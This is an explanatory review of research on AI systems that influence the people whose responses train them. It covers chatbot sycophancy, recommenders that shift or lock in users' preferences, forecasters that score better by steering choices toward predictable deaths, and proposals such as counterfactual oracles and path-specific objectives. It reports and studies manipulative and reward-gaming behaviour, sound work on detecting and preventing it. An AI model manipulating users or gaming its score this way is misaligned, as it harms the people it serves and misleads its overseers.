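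Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't ask for sycophancy, but one set of instructions rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent when the judges favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random gave mixed results.

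Giving a chatbot information about its user made a larger difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. The users were synthetic, and the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Measurements made through developers' interfaces may also differ from what people see in an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports such differences after comparing the two for four leading chatbots.

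### Separating the user's leaning from the chatbot's effect

If a chatbot agrees with a user and she then does what she was already inclined to do, the conversation may have had no effect on her. To separate people's prior leanings from the chatbot's influence, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they were randomly assigned to no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or a conversation with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

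The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and for the more sycophantic version the figure was 77 per cent. The table gives the gap between the final decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions, in standard deviations:

| Conversation before deciding | Gap between opposite leanings |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
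| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which 82 per cent of 249 surveyed experts had not expected. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this mainly to the information in its replies, since people's answers also became more accurate when a question had a correct answer. The additional sycophancy almost entirely cancelled this effect, but it did not leave people significantly further apart than having no conversation did. Without the first row, readers might attribute the large gap after an agreeable conversation to the chatbot.

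They point out that earlier studies often lacked such a comparison. In one, by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair a personal conflict than people who talked to one instructed to be the opposite. We can't tell from that difference how either group would have felt without a chatbot.

Participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. On average, every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but this imbalance had not trended upward since 2024. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies have already matched the level of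 agreement users like best. If so, more sycophancy would not raise approval, but training on approval would not reduce sycophancy either.

The conversations lasted at most four minutes and mostly concerned low-stakes or hypothetical choices. Someone who confides in a chatbot for months may respond differently. An average over 1,510 people would also barely change if the harm fell on a group as small as the 2 per cent of users whom the chatbot learned to target in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

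## Objectives designed not to reward influence

Developers could keep training systems on people's responses but change the objective so that influencing people no longer raises the system's score. Most proposals for doing this compare what happened with a baseline of what would have happened otherwise, such as the outcome if nobody had read a forecast, or the tastes a viewer would have had without the recommender.

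### Why a more complete accuracy score does not help

A simpler idea is to keep the accuracy score and have the forecaster allow for her own influence. She works out how people would react to every possible forecast, then publishes the one that will be most accurate once they have reacted. But this is the same as minimising the performative risk, so it makes steering part of the best solution.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One group of patients has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No forecast for this group can come true, because any forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70 per cent. With that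 forecast, the patients get no extra care, 90 per cent of them die, and the expected error is 0.13. A forecast just above 70 per cent would cut deaths to 20 per cent, but its expected error would be 0.41.

Requiring a forecast that comes true, when one exists, can also lead to deaths. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model of pneumonia deaths based on a study in Pittsburgh. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals had always sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, they would send patients with asthma home, where these patients would do much worse.

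Suppose an asthma patient's risk of death is 30 per cent at home and 10 per cent in hospital, and the share of these patients whom doctors admit rises steadily from none at a forecast of 10 per cent to all at a forecast of 30 per cent. The only forecast that comes true is 20 per cent, at which doctors admit half the patients and 20 per cent die. A forecast of 30 per cent would be wrong, but doctors would admit every patient and the death rate would halve to 10 per cent. With these numbers, that forecast also has the lowest squared error, so minimising the error would help these patients, whereas it harmed the patients in Hudson's example.

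Some researchers suggest choosing forecasts for their good effects instead. Zezulka and Genin object that people who use such forecasts will stop trusting them. In their hypothetical example, modellers want more unemployed women to get training. Caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so the modellers label more women there as moderate risk. The caseworkers notice the figures have shifted, suspect the modellers are understating the risks, and start reserving places for people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. Such forecasts also can't help people who disagree about the goal, because the modellers have already built a goal into them.

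Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting what would happen under each available decision, such as a worker's risk with training and her risk without it. A single "high risk" label could mean that she needs help or that help would make no difference. In earlier work with Swiss records, they found that training tended to help high-risk workers most, although these workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes. A forecast of what usually happens to such workers would not show how much training could help them.

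### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

The outcome under a rejected decision never happens, so scoring this kind of forecast takes some ingenuity. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deal with the case in which the alternative is that nobody reads the forecast at all. An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. They worried that a very capable oracle might word its answers to manipulate its users, and proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which works as follows:

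1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer, which it does with a small probability.
3. If it erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

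The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, and S is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error. An answer that people read earns nothing whatever they do next, so the oracle can't gain by influencing them. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked causal diagrams, one for the actual world and one for a world where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

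Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecasts. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6, and the only published forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it kept predicting what profits would have been if nobody had read the forecasts.

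How much this matters depends on the question. An investor who wants to know next year's actual profit gets the wrong number. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that for someone asking about future dangers, the best prediction is one that people prevent from coming true. A flood warning, for example, is useful because it describes what would happen if nobody acted on it.

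The method also restricts what people can ask. After an erasure, the automatic system has to be able to check the answer, and people have to behave as the question assumes. For example, asking whether a treatment will work is informative only if doctors would try the treatment without having read the answer. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would predict what happens once they have read the second oracle's answer.

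Erasing answers also leaves some users without one and gives the system little to learn from. If the process erases one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions produce only 100 cases for learning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so users always get their answers. Those answers are then only as good as the world model's predictions of what people would do without them.

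Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of permitted answers, such as yes and no. People read the answer before it is scored, so if the oracle names a company's shares as next week's best performer, its answer could still make them rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Paying forecasters relative to one another

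The intensive care unit has to decide whether to give a patient extra care, so it needs to know more than what would happen if nobody read the forecast. It could ask for two conditional forecasts, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. The unit's choice can't make either forecast wrong, because each assumes a choice. But the forecasts still influence the choice, and only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored.

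An honest forecaster reports a 20 per cent risk of death with extra care and 90 per cent without. The hospital gives the care, and her expected squared error is 0.16. If she falsely reports 95 per cent with extra care, the hospital withholds it, her 90 per cent forecast is scored, and the expected error falls to 0.09. She scores better by causing deaths, because the outcome is more predictable without care.

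According to Hudson, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no solution with a single forecaster if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. Paying the forecaster more when patients live could work, but the decision maker would then have to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each one relative to the others. If s is an ordinary strictly proper score for the option actually chosen, forecaster i receives

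Sᵢ = sᵢ − (the average of s over the other forecasters).

With two forecasters and squared error, A's payment is B's error minus A's error. For each option, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast, then chooses the option that looks best. The table gives the results for the patients in the example, with each pair of forecasts showing the risk of death without extra care and then with it:

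| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Hospital's choice | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | Extra care | 0 |
| 90%, 95% | 90%, 20% | Extra care | −0.56 |
| 10%, 20% | 90%, 20% | No extra care | −0.64 |
| 90%, 95% | 90%, 95% | No extra care | 0 |

In the second row, A tries to discourage extra care but fails because B has given a more favourable forecast. In the third, A succeeds by making it look safe to go without extra care, but loses because that forecast is now the one that is scored. Steering the hospital towards predictable deaths gives neither forecaster an advantage, because it equally reduces the error each would have made with an honest forecast.

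In the last row, both forecasters lie and the hospital makes the wrong choice. But B could switch to the truth, which would lead the hospital to give extra care and earn B 0.56 at A's expense. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing her own forecasts, the decision maker picks the option she would pick if she knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only relative payments of this kind achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the same result by accident.

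The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If A knows more than B about one option, A's expected payment is higher when the hospital chooses that option, so A has a reason to steer the hospital towards it. Forecasts for rejected options can also be somewhat wrong without penalty, although the hospital can correct this by sometimes choosing at random among the options it finds acceptable.

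The options must also be detailed enough that the forecast can't influence the outcome. If a diner asks only which restaurant she would enjoy, a forecast that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to order something cheap. More detailed options remove this influence, but their number grows quickly. Hudson shows that repeatedly comparing one half of the options with the other finds the best one, in about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

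Hudson tested scoring a model relative to a competitor in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately accounted for each forecast's effect on the decision. A model trained on its own accuracy became the most accurate about the actions chosen, but its forecasts across all actions got worse and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When the model competed against a copy of itself, both its overall accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. This competition also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The simulation used a randomly generated environment, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with real forecasts.

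### Ignoring reward that flows through the user

A forecast can still be scored if it is erased before anyone reads it, but this doesn't work for a recommender, because nobody can click on a menu they haven't seen. A recommender therefore needs a different way to separate the clicks it may count from those it should ignore. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the parts of the world that it calls *delicate*, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence. A person's political opinions are an example, since few people would trust an engineer to specify which opinions a recommender should encourage.

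A menu can raise the number of clicks directly, because the viewer likes what is on it, or indirectly, by changing her tastes and therefore her later clicks. A *path-specific objective* counts the direct effect and leaves out the indirect one. For a possible action a, it is

U(a) = the total reward after a, calculated as if the delicate state were Z(ā),

where Z(ā) is what the delicate state would have been after a default action ā. The viewer's real tastes can still change. The objective only prevents the system from earning anything by changing them.

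For the simulated left-wing user who became easier to please after seeing right-wing posts, thirty left-wing posts in a row would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. If the objective scores posts by her initial tastes, each right-wing post is worth 0.1 clicks and each left-wing post 0.4. The second sequence is then worth only 9.9 clicks and the first is still worth 12, so the system scores higher by showing her only left-wing posts.

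A system trained in this way can still respond to changes it did not seek. In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent could take a long route worth 1 point, or push a person into a river and take a short route worth 10. An ordinary agent pushed the person. When training treated the person's position as delicate and fixed it on the path, the short route appeared worthless, so the agent took the long one. But if a random error put the person in the river, the agent took the short route.

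Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the baseline. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, such as picking articles at random. If that is too difficult, engineers can assume that tastes develop according to some rule, or that they stay as they are now.

They tried all three baselines on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' experiments. They changed only the score that decided which recommenders the simulation copied, so that it counted the clicks readers would have given with their baseline tastes. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may reasonably win loyalty by being good. All three slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the simulated default policy did slightly better than the other two. Context swapping, which moves recommenders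 between copies of the site, slowed the change at first but led to more of it by the end.

Interests still shifted under all three baselines. The simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw, so any accurate recommender strengthened their existing interests by repeatedly showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require, for safety, that the delicate state be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. In their example, the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalise her. A path-specific recommender would show it to her because she likes it, and would radicalise her even though its objective doesn't reward doing so.

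An objective that leaves out an indirect effect also leaves out any harm that effect does to the score. In the earlier example, clickbait earned 4 points on the first visit but only 1 afterwards, because viewers had lost trust. If the objective fixes trust at its original level, clickbait appears to be worth 4 on every visit, twice as much as an ordinary video. Engineers therefore have to decide which changes in a viewer are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

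Experiments alone also can't measure a path-specific effect over more than one step, because nobody can show a person a menu while giving her the tastes she would have had without it. The service needs a simulation or extra assumptions about cause and effect, and some way to observe tastes or beliefs.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

The preference model that Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2022 can supply such a simulation. They also used it to train a recommender, penalizing it for moving people away from a *trust region*. They define this region with a set of "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful.

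Let r(u) be the value of the item a viewer chooses, judged by preferences u. If u_t are her actual preferences at step t and u_t^safe are those she would have had under a safe shift, the distance between the two is the expected value of

D = Σ [r(u_t) − r(u_t^safe)], summed over all steps.

The distance is large if she is happy with what she chooses only because the recommender has changed her. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, the preferences she started with, u₀, and those she would have had with random menus, u_t^random. Subtracting a multiple of each distance from the viewer's engagement, then rescaling, gives the objective

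Σ E[r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(u_t^random)],

where ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the baselines count. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

The table compares the ordinary long-term recommender with two penalised ones. The first learned by interacting with the simulated users, and the second learned from a model estimated from a log of their choices, as a real service would have to.

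| Preferences used to judge the items | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, trained on the estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Those they would have had with random menus | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The penalty reduced current engagement by about 30 per cent, but users ended up with items they would also have valued by their original standards. Using the estimated model worked almost as well as having direct access to users, which is encouraging because a service can't try out harmful recommenders on people to train a safe one. But the simulated users followed known rules for making choices, and a real service would have to guess those rules.

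A penalty discourages influence but doesn't rule it out. With equal weights, a change that adds 3 points by a viewer's current preferences and takes off 1 point by each baseline still raises the objective. Larger weights on the baselines would discourage that change, but also changes the viewer might welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. A service that relied only on a viewer's starting preferences would have an incentive to keep her from developing new ones.

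### When a person's preferences disagree

In a 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues considered whose preferences should count. In their model, each step has a state of the world, s, and a state of the person, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action a can change both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in state θ would give to a step in which action a changes the world from s to s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward function, but here the same step can have several values, depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

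They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the preferences the person would have in every state they could reach. For example, suppose a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now would give −100 points each time the system showed him conspiracy theories, even if his future self enjoyed them. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give +100 each time, even when the theories were shown to his former self. The best policy by his current preferences is never to show him the theories, but by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, it is always to show them.

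The second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. The table compares eight objectives on the two cases. All eight add up the value of every step, but they differ in which preferences they use to judge that value.

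| Objective | Preferences that judge step t | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Those he has at step t | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Urges him towards poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Those he started with | Leaves him alone | Urges him towards poetry |
| Natural-shift | Those he would have had by step t if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Urges him towards poetry |
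| Constrained | Those he has at step t, but the system may not change how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those he has at step t, counting only that step | Leaves him alone | Urges him towards poetry |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set he could have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

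Training recommenders on clicks with reinforcement learning comes closest to the current objective. Training chatbots on ratings resembles the final objective, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty both resemble the natural-shift objective.

The current objective can favour a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a person in her original state gives 5 points to a step in which the system does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences her. In her influenced state, she would give 25 and 20 respectively. Both versions prefer the system to do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, but influencing her every time scores 180, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything. Adding these scores assumes that a point means the same to both versions, and Carroll and colleagues describe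 that assumption as contested.

### Lock-in and the veto

A system scored by initial preferences gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, so it leaves Bob alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the system scores best by continuing to show him the theories. If he later lost interest for some other reason, it would score higher by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Recording Bob's preferences again later might not correct this, as with Charlie, the therapy chatbot's patient.

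Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for changing that person. Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, so the system gets more reward by making him one, even though, once a poet, he would rate every step at −10. The natural-shift objective has the same problem, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system. Even if an objective gives no reward for preference changes themselves, it can still favour actions that cause them.

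The constrained objective avoids this by forbidding any policy that makes preferences develop differently than they would without the system. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, the only policy left was to do nothing. The constraint would also rule out a therapist or a teacher whose purpose is to help people change.

The unambiguously desirable objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits some influence. If EU_θ(π) is the total value that version θ of the person expects from policy π, the policy must satisfy

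EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

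But every version has a veto. If one version rates doing nothing as the best possible policy, the system may only follow policies that this version rates just as highly. Bob's current self gives −100 to every showing, so the system can never show him the theories, however the conspiracy theorist he would become would rate them. That seems right for Bob, but the same rule forbids help that many people would want. For example, a fitness assistant can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want to be nudged then, but once she has exercised, she is glad and wants the assistant to nudge her whenever she is tired. The assistant still can't nudge her, because the tired Diana has a veto.

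Carroll and colleagues gave Diana and Bob the same numbers. Anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must rely on something outside those numbers, such as the belief that exercise is good for people or that conspiracy theories are false. No general rule that uses only the reward functions and how they change can treat the two cases differently. The privileged objective can do so only because the designers decide separately for each case which version of the person is right.

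Using "doing nothing" as a baseline requires choosing what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues choose showing ordinary news, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A service could equally choose random menus or a chronological feed, and a policy might look harmless compared with one baseline and manipulative compared with another.

### If influence can't be avoided

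Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that there is no uninfluenced preference to protect, because people form preferences through what they do, the tools they use and the questions others ask them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although the two figures contain the same information. Even measuring a preference can therefore change it. Schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and many people consider this legitimate. On this view, we should govern influence, and eliminating it is neither possible nor desirable.

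They criticise the requirement that every version of a person approve because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their alternative is for the system to increase a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. If D_t measures that conflict at step t, a policy is allowed only if

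Σ γᵗ D_t ≤ ε,

where γ, at most 1, can give less weight to later conflict, and ε is how much conflict the designers will tolerate. Another limit requires that, looking back at the end, she would not strongly prefer some other course that had been readily available.

That second limit has the same weakness as the final objective, because Bob the conspiracy theorist may look back with satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and how far a system may distort people's beliefs. These limits would probably protect Bob, since he comes to want conspiracy theories by coming to believe them. But the proposal is a sketch. It doesn't specify how to measure conflict between a person's layers of preference, it depends on an estimate of well-being that nobody can check directly, and someone has to choose the tolerances.

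The two sides disagree less than their proposals suggest. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be the main benefit of an educational or therapeutic system, and they conclude that designers have to judge which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran accept that unrestricted training will reward manipulation. They disagree about whether a system should do nothing when it is unclear whether its influence is acceptable. Doing nothing would defeat the purpose of a tutor that a pupil has chosen, but the case for caution is stronger for a feed that can affect millions of people who haven't asked it to change them.

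A service could leave some of the judgement to its users by telling them how each available feed would probably change them. This would apply Zezulka and Genin's recommendation to forecast the result of each decision. Paying forecasters based on their performance relative to one another would give them less reason to slant the forecasts. Users would still choose by their current preferences. Derek might hear that poetry would make him unhappy and choose it anyway, but he would at least choose it knowing this.

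## Measuring preferences and influence independently of the score

Researchers can't tell from an accuracy score alone whether a system understands its users or has shaped them. To distinguish the two, they need either data the system did not influence, such as what people said before using it, or an experiment that randomly varies its influence.

### Asking people in advance

MovieLens is a non-commercial film recommender run by a laboratory at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, its home page showed members the title of a film and asked whether they had seen it. If they hadn't, it asked how many stars they expected to give it. *You Know What You Will Like*, a study from November 2026, compares these guesses with the ratings that some members later gave.

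Members made 26,020 guesses, and 551 of these, from 277 members, led to a rating at least a day later. The researchers excluded quicker ratings because most of them arrived within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched the film. They compared the guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with recommenders they had trained on tens of millions of ratings:

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
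|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 64 to 67% |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column covers pairs of films to which the same member later gave different ratings, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. On this measure, the gap between members and the trained recommenders is small enough to be due to chance.

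Most of the rated films came from the hundred that MovieLens ranked highest for the member. Among these, its predictions ordered later ratings correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for members' guesses. A recommender must choose among such films when it fills a page. Its accuracy across the whole catalogue can hide this weakness, because telling good films from bad ones is easier than predicting which good films a particular person will like.

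Adding a member's guess to the trained recommenders' inputs cut squared error by 26 per cent, so members knew something about their tastes that was not in their past ratings. But the recommenders did at least as well as members on old films that many people had rated.

Guessing a rating might influence the rating a person later gives, since people may want to be consistent. The researchers could check this because members sometimes said they had not seen a film they had already rated, typically about four years earlier. For 238 such films, the guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses can't have influenced.

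Advance guesses can also help detect whether a displayed prediction influences ratings. Suppose a viewer expects to give a film 3 stars, the service displays a prediction of 4, and she gives it 3.4. The prediction is 1 star from her guess but only 0.6 stars from her rating. If predictions are consistently closer to ratings than to guesses, the display may be influencing the ratings. But the film may also have been better than she expected, so the service would need to compare her rating with those of people who didn't see the prediction.

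The MovieLens results come from an unusual group. Members left 98.8 per cent of the 3 million prompts unanswered, and those who answered were film enthusiasts. They also chose what to watch, and later rated 10.2 per cent of the films they had expected to give five stars but only 0.6 per cent of those they had expected to give one. The guesses were still well ahead after the rated films were weighted to resemble the unrated ones. This correction assumes that, among members with the same recorded characteristics and guesses, liking a film did not affect the chance of rating it.

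Recommendations may also have influenced the guesses. MovieLens displays predicted ratings throughout its site. Few members seem to have copied them, since guesses matched the prediction to the nearest half star 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.1 per cent expected by chance. But an earlier experiment on the site found that recommendations shift members' expectations. Asking a member about a film before recommending it can't remove the influence of other films MovieLens has recommended to her over the years.

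### What people click on and what they say they want

Researchers can also ask people whether they want what they click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

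Participants valued the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so anyone judging by time spent alone would have concluded that people preferred the algorithm's choices. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, and participants felt worse about the opposing political side after reading them.

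Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When a reader wanted two tweets equally, choosing the less hostile one greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

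A gap between clicks and stated wishes is evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people want, but not that the system has changed them. A user may always have clicked on angry tweets and wished she didn't. A system that changed both her clicks and her wishes might also leave no gap. The comparison with the latest tweets doesn't fully isolate the influence of Twitter's algorithm either, because the algorithm affects whom people follow and therefore what appears in the chronological feed.

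Later studies disagree about how much asking people what they want to see improves their feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts as they wanted to see them. Their feeds resembled a feed designed to maximise engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Unlike the simulated Twitter feeds, they contained about as many opposing views as the engagement feed. But in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which built feeds from interviews with users, participants preferred the new feed 40 per cent of the time and the standard one 38 per cent. The interview-based feeds drew more strong reactions, both for and against.

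Even a feed based on stated wishes may depend on what the platform has already selected. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that lets people use sliders to promote or demote posts expressing values such as humility. The tool only reorders posts from the platform's algorithmic feed, so a post the engagement algorithm left out can't appear, however well it fits the user's values.

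### Varying exposure at random

A service can measure its own influence by removing some of it at random. The three main ways to do this answer different questions:

| What varies at random | What the comparison identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person gets the recommender (those who don't are a *holdout group*) | The recommender's total effect on that person | How it had the effect, and any effects on both groups, such as changes in what people post |
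| Which items are on the menu, or their order | How people respond to items or positions the system would not have chosen | Changes in taste caused by earlier menus |
| Whether the predicted rating is visible | How far the display pulls ratings towards it | The effect of choosing that item in the first place |

In *The Value of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a MovieLens experiment that combined several of these methods. For each member, they took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. From each group, they randomly chose one film to leave out of the experiment's prompts and recommendations, one to ask the member about, and one to ask about and possibly recommend. The question showed the film's poster but not its predicted rating.

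If members watch more of the films they were only asked about than of those left out, drawing attention to a film is enough to increase viewing. If they watch still more of the films in the recommended set, recommendations have an additional effect. Aridor and colleagues also planned to ask about some films both before and after recommending them, to see whether members' expectations moved towards the prediction. They added random noise when choosing each day's recommendations, so the films recommended to each member depended partly on chance.

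This design compares films seen by the same person, so it can't completely isolate the films from one another. Aridor and colleagues expected that recommending one film would make members more certain about similar ones, including films left out of the experiment. Assigning people, rather than films, to different groups avoids this problem but requires many more participants.

Other experiments isolate the effect of an item's position. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people browsed screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. The researchers moved the same posts to different positions and either showed or hid the vote and comment counts. A service's ordinary records combine a post's appeal with the effects of its position and apparent popularity, and this design separates them.

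For chatbots, the equivalent of a holdout group is people who don't talk to the chatbot, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on sycophancy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports tests on about 10,100 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them had no contact with an AI system, and the rest talked to one of two versions that the researchers had steered towards manipulation in different ways.

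Companies can run such experiments more easily than outsiders, but outsiders have found workarounds. Velez and colleagues let participants import instructions and preferences from their usual chatbot to make it easier to switch to the researchers' own. Consent is another difficulty. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) argues that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. Its researchers therefore recruited people for a separate randomised trial, which also let them survey people without relying on the few users who volunteer answers.

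These experiments measure effects on viewing, ratings or beliefs, but a service could also test whether its recommender makes people easier to predict. It could give a random group random menus for a year while everyone else used the recommender. For the next month, everyone would get random menus, and engineers would train a separate model on the same number of responses from each group. If the model for the recommender's users predicted new responses better, the recommender would have made the remaining users more predictable. The service would then have to check whether this happened because users' tastes changed or because some users left.

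### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour. For N users, a company's *performative power* is

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], with the sum running over every user u.

Here z(u) is the data about user u under the current system, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f, such as changing its ranking. The investigator chooses which data and actions to consider and how to measure the distance, dist, between two outcomes. E is the expected value.

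Suppose a service could rearrange its home page so that half its viewers watched ten more minutes of news a day and the other half watched ten fewer. Average viewing would stay the same, but the service's performative power over minutes of news would be at least 10. An experiment that compared only the averages would find no effect. Such experiments therefore give a lower limit on power, and the estimate can also be too low if they test only some of the actions a company could take.

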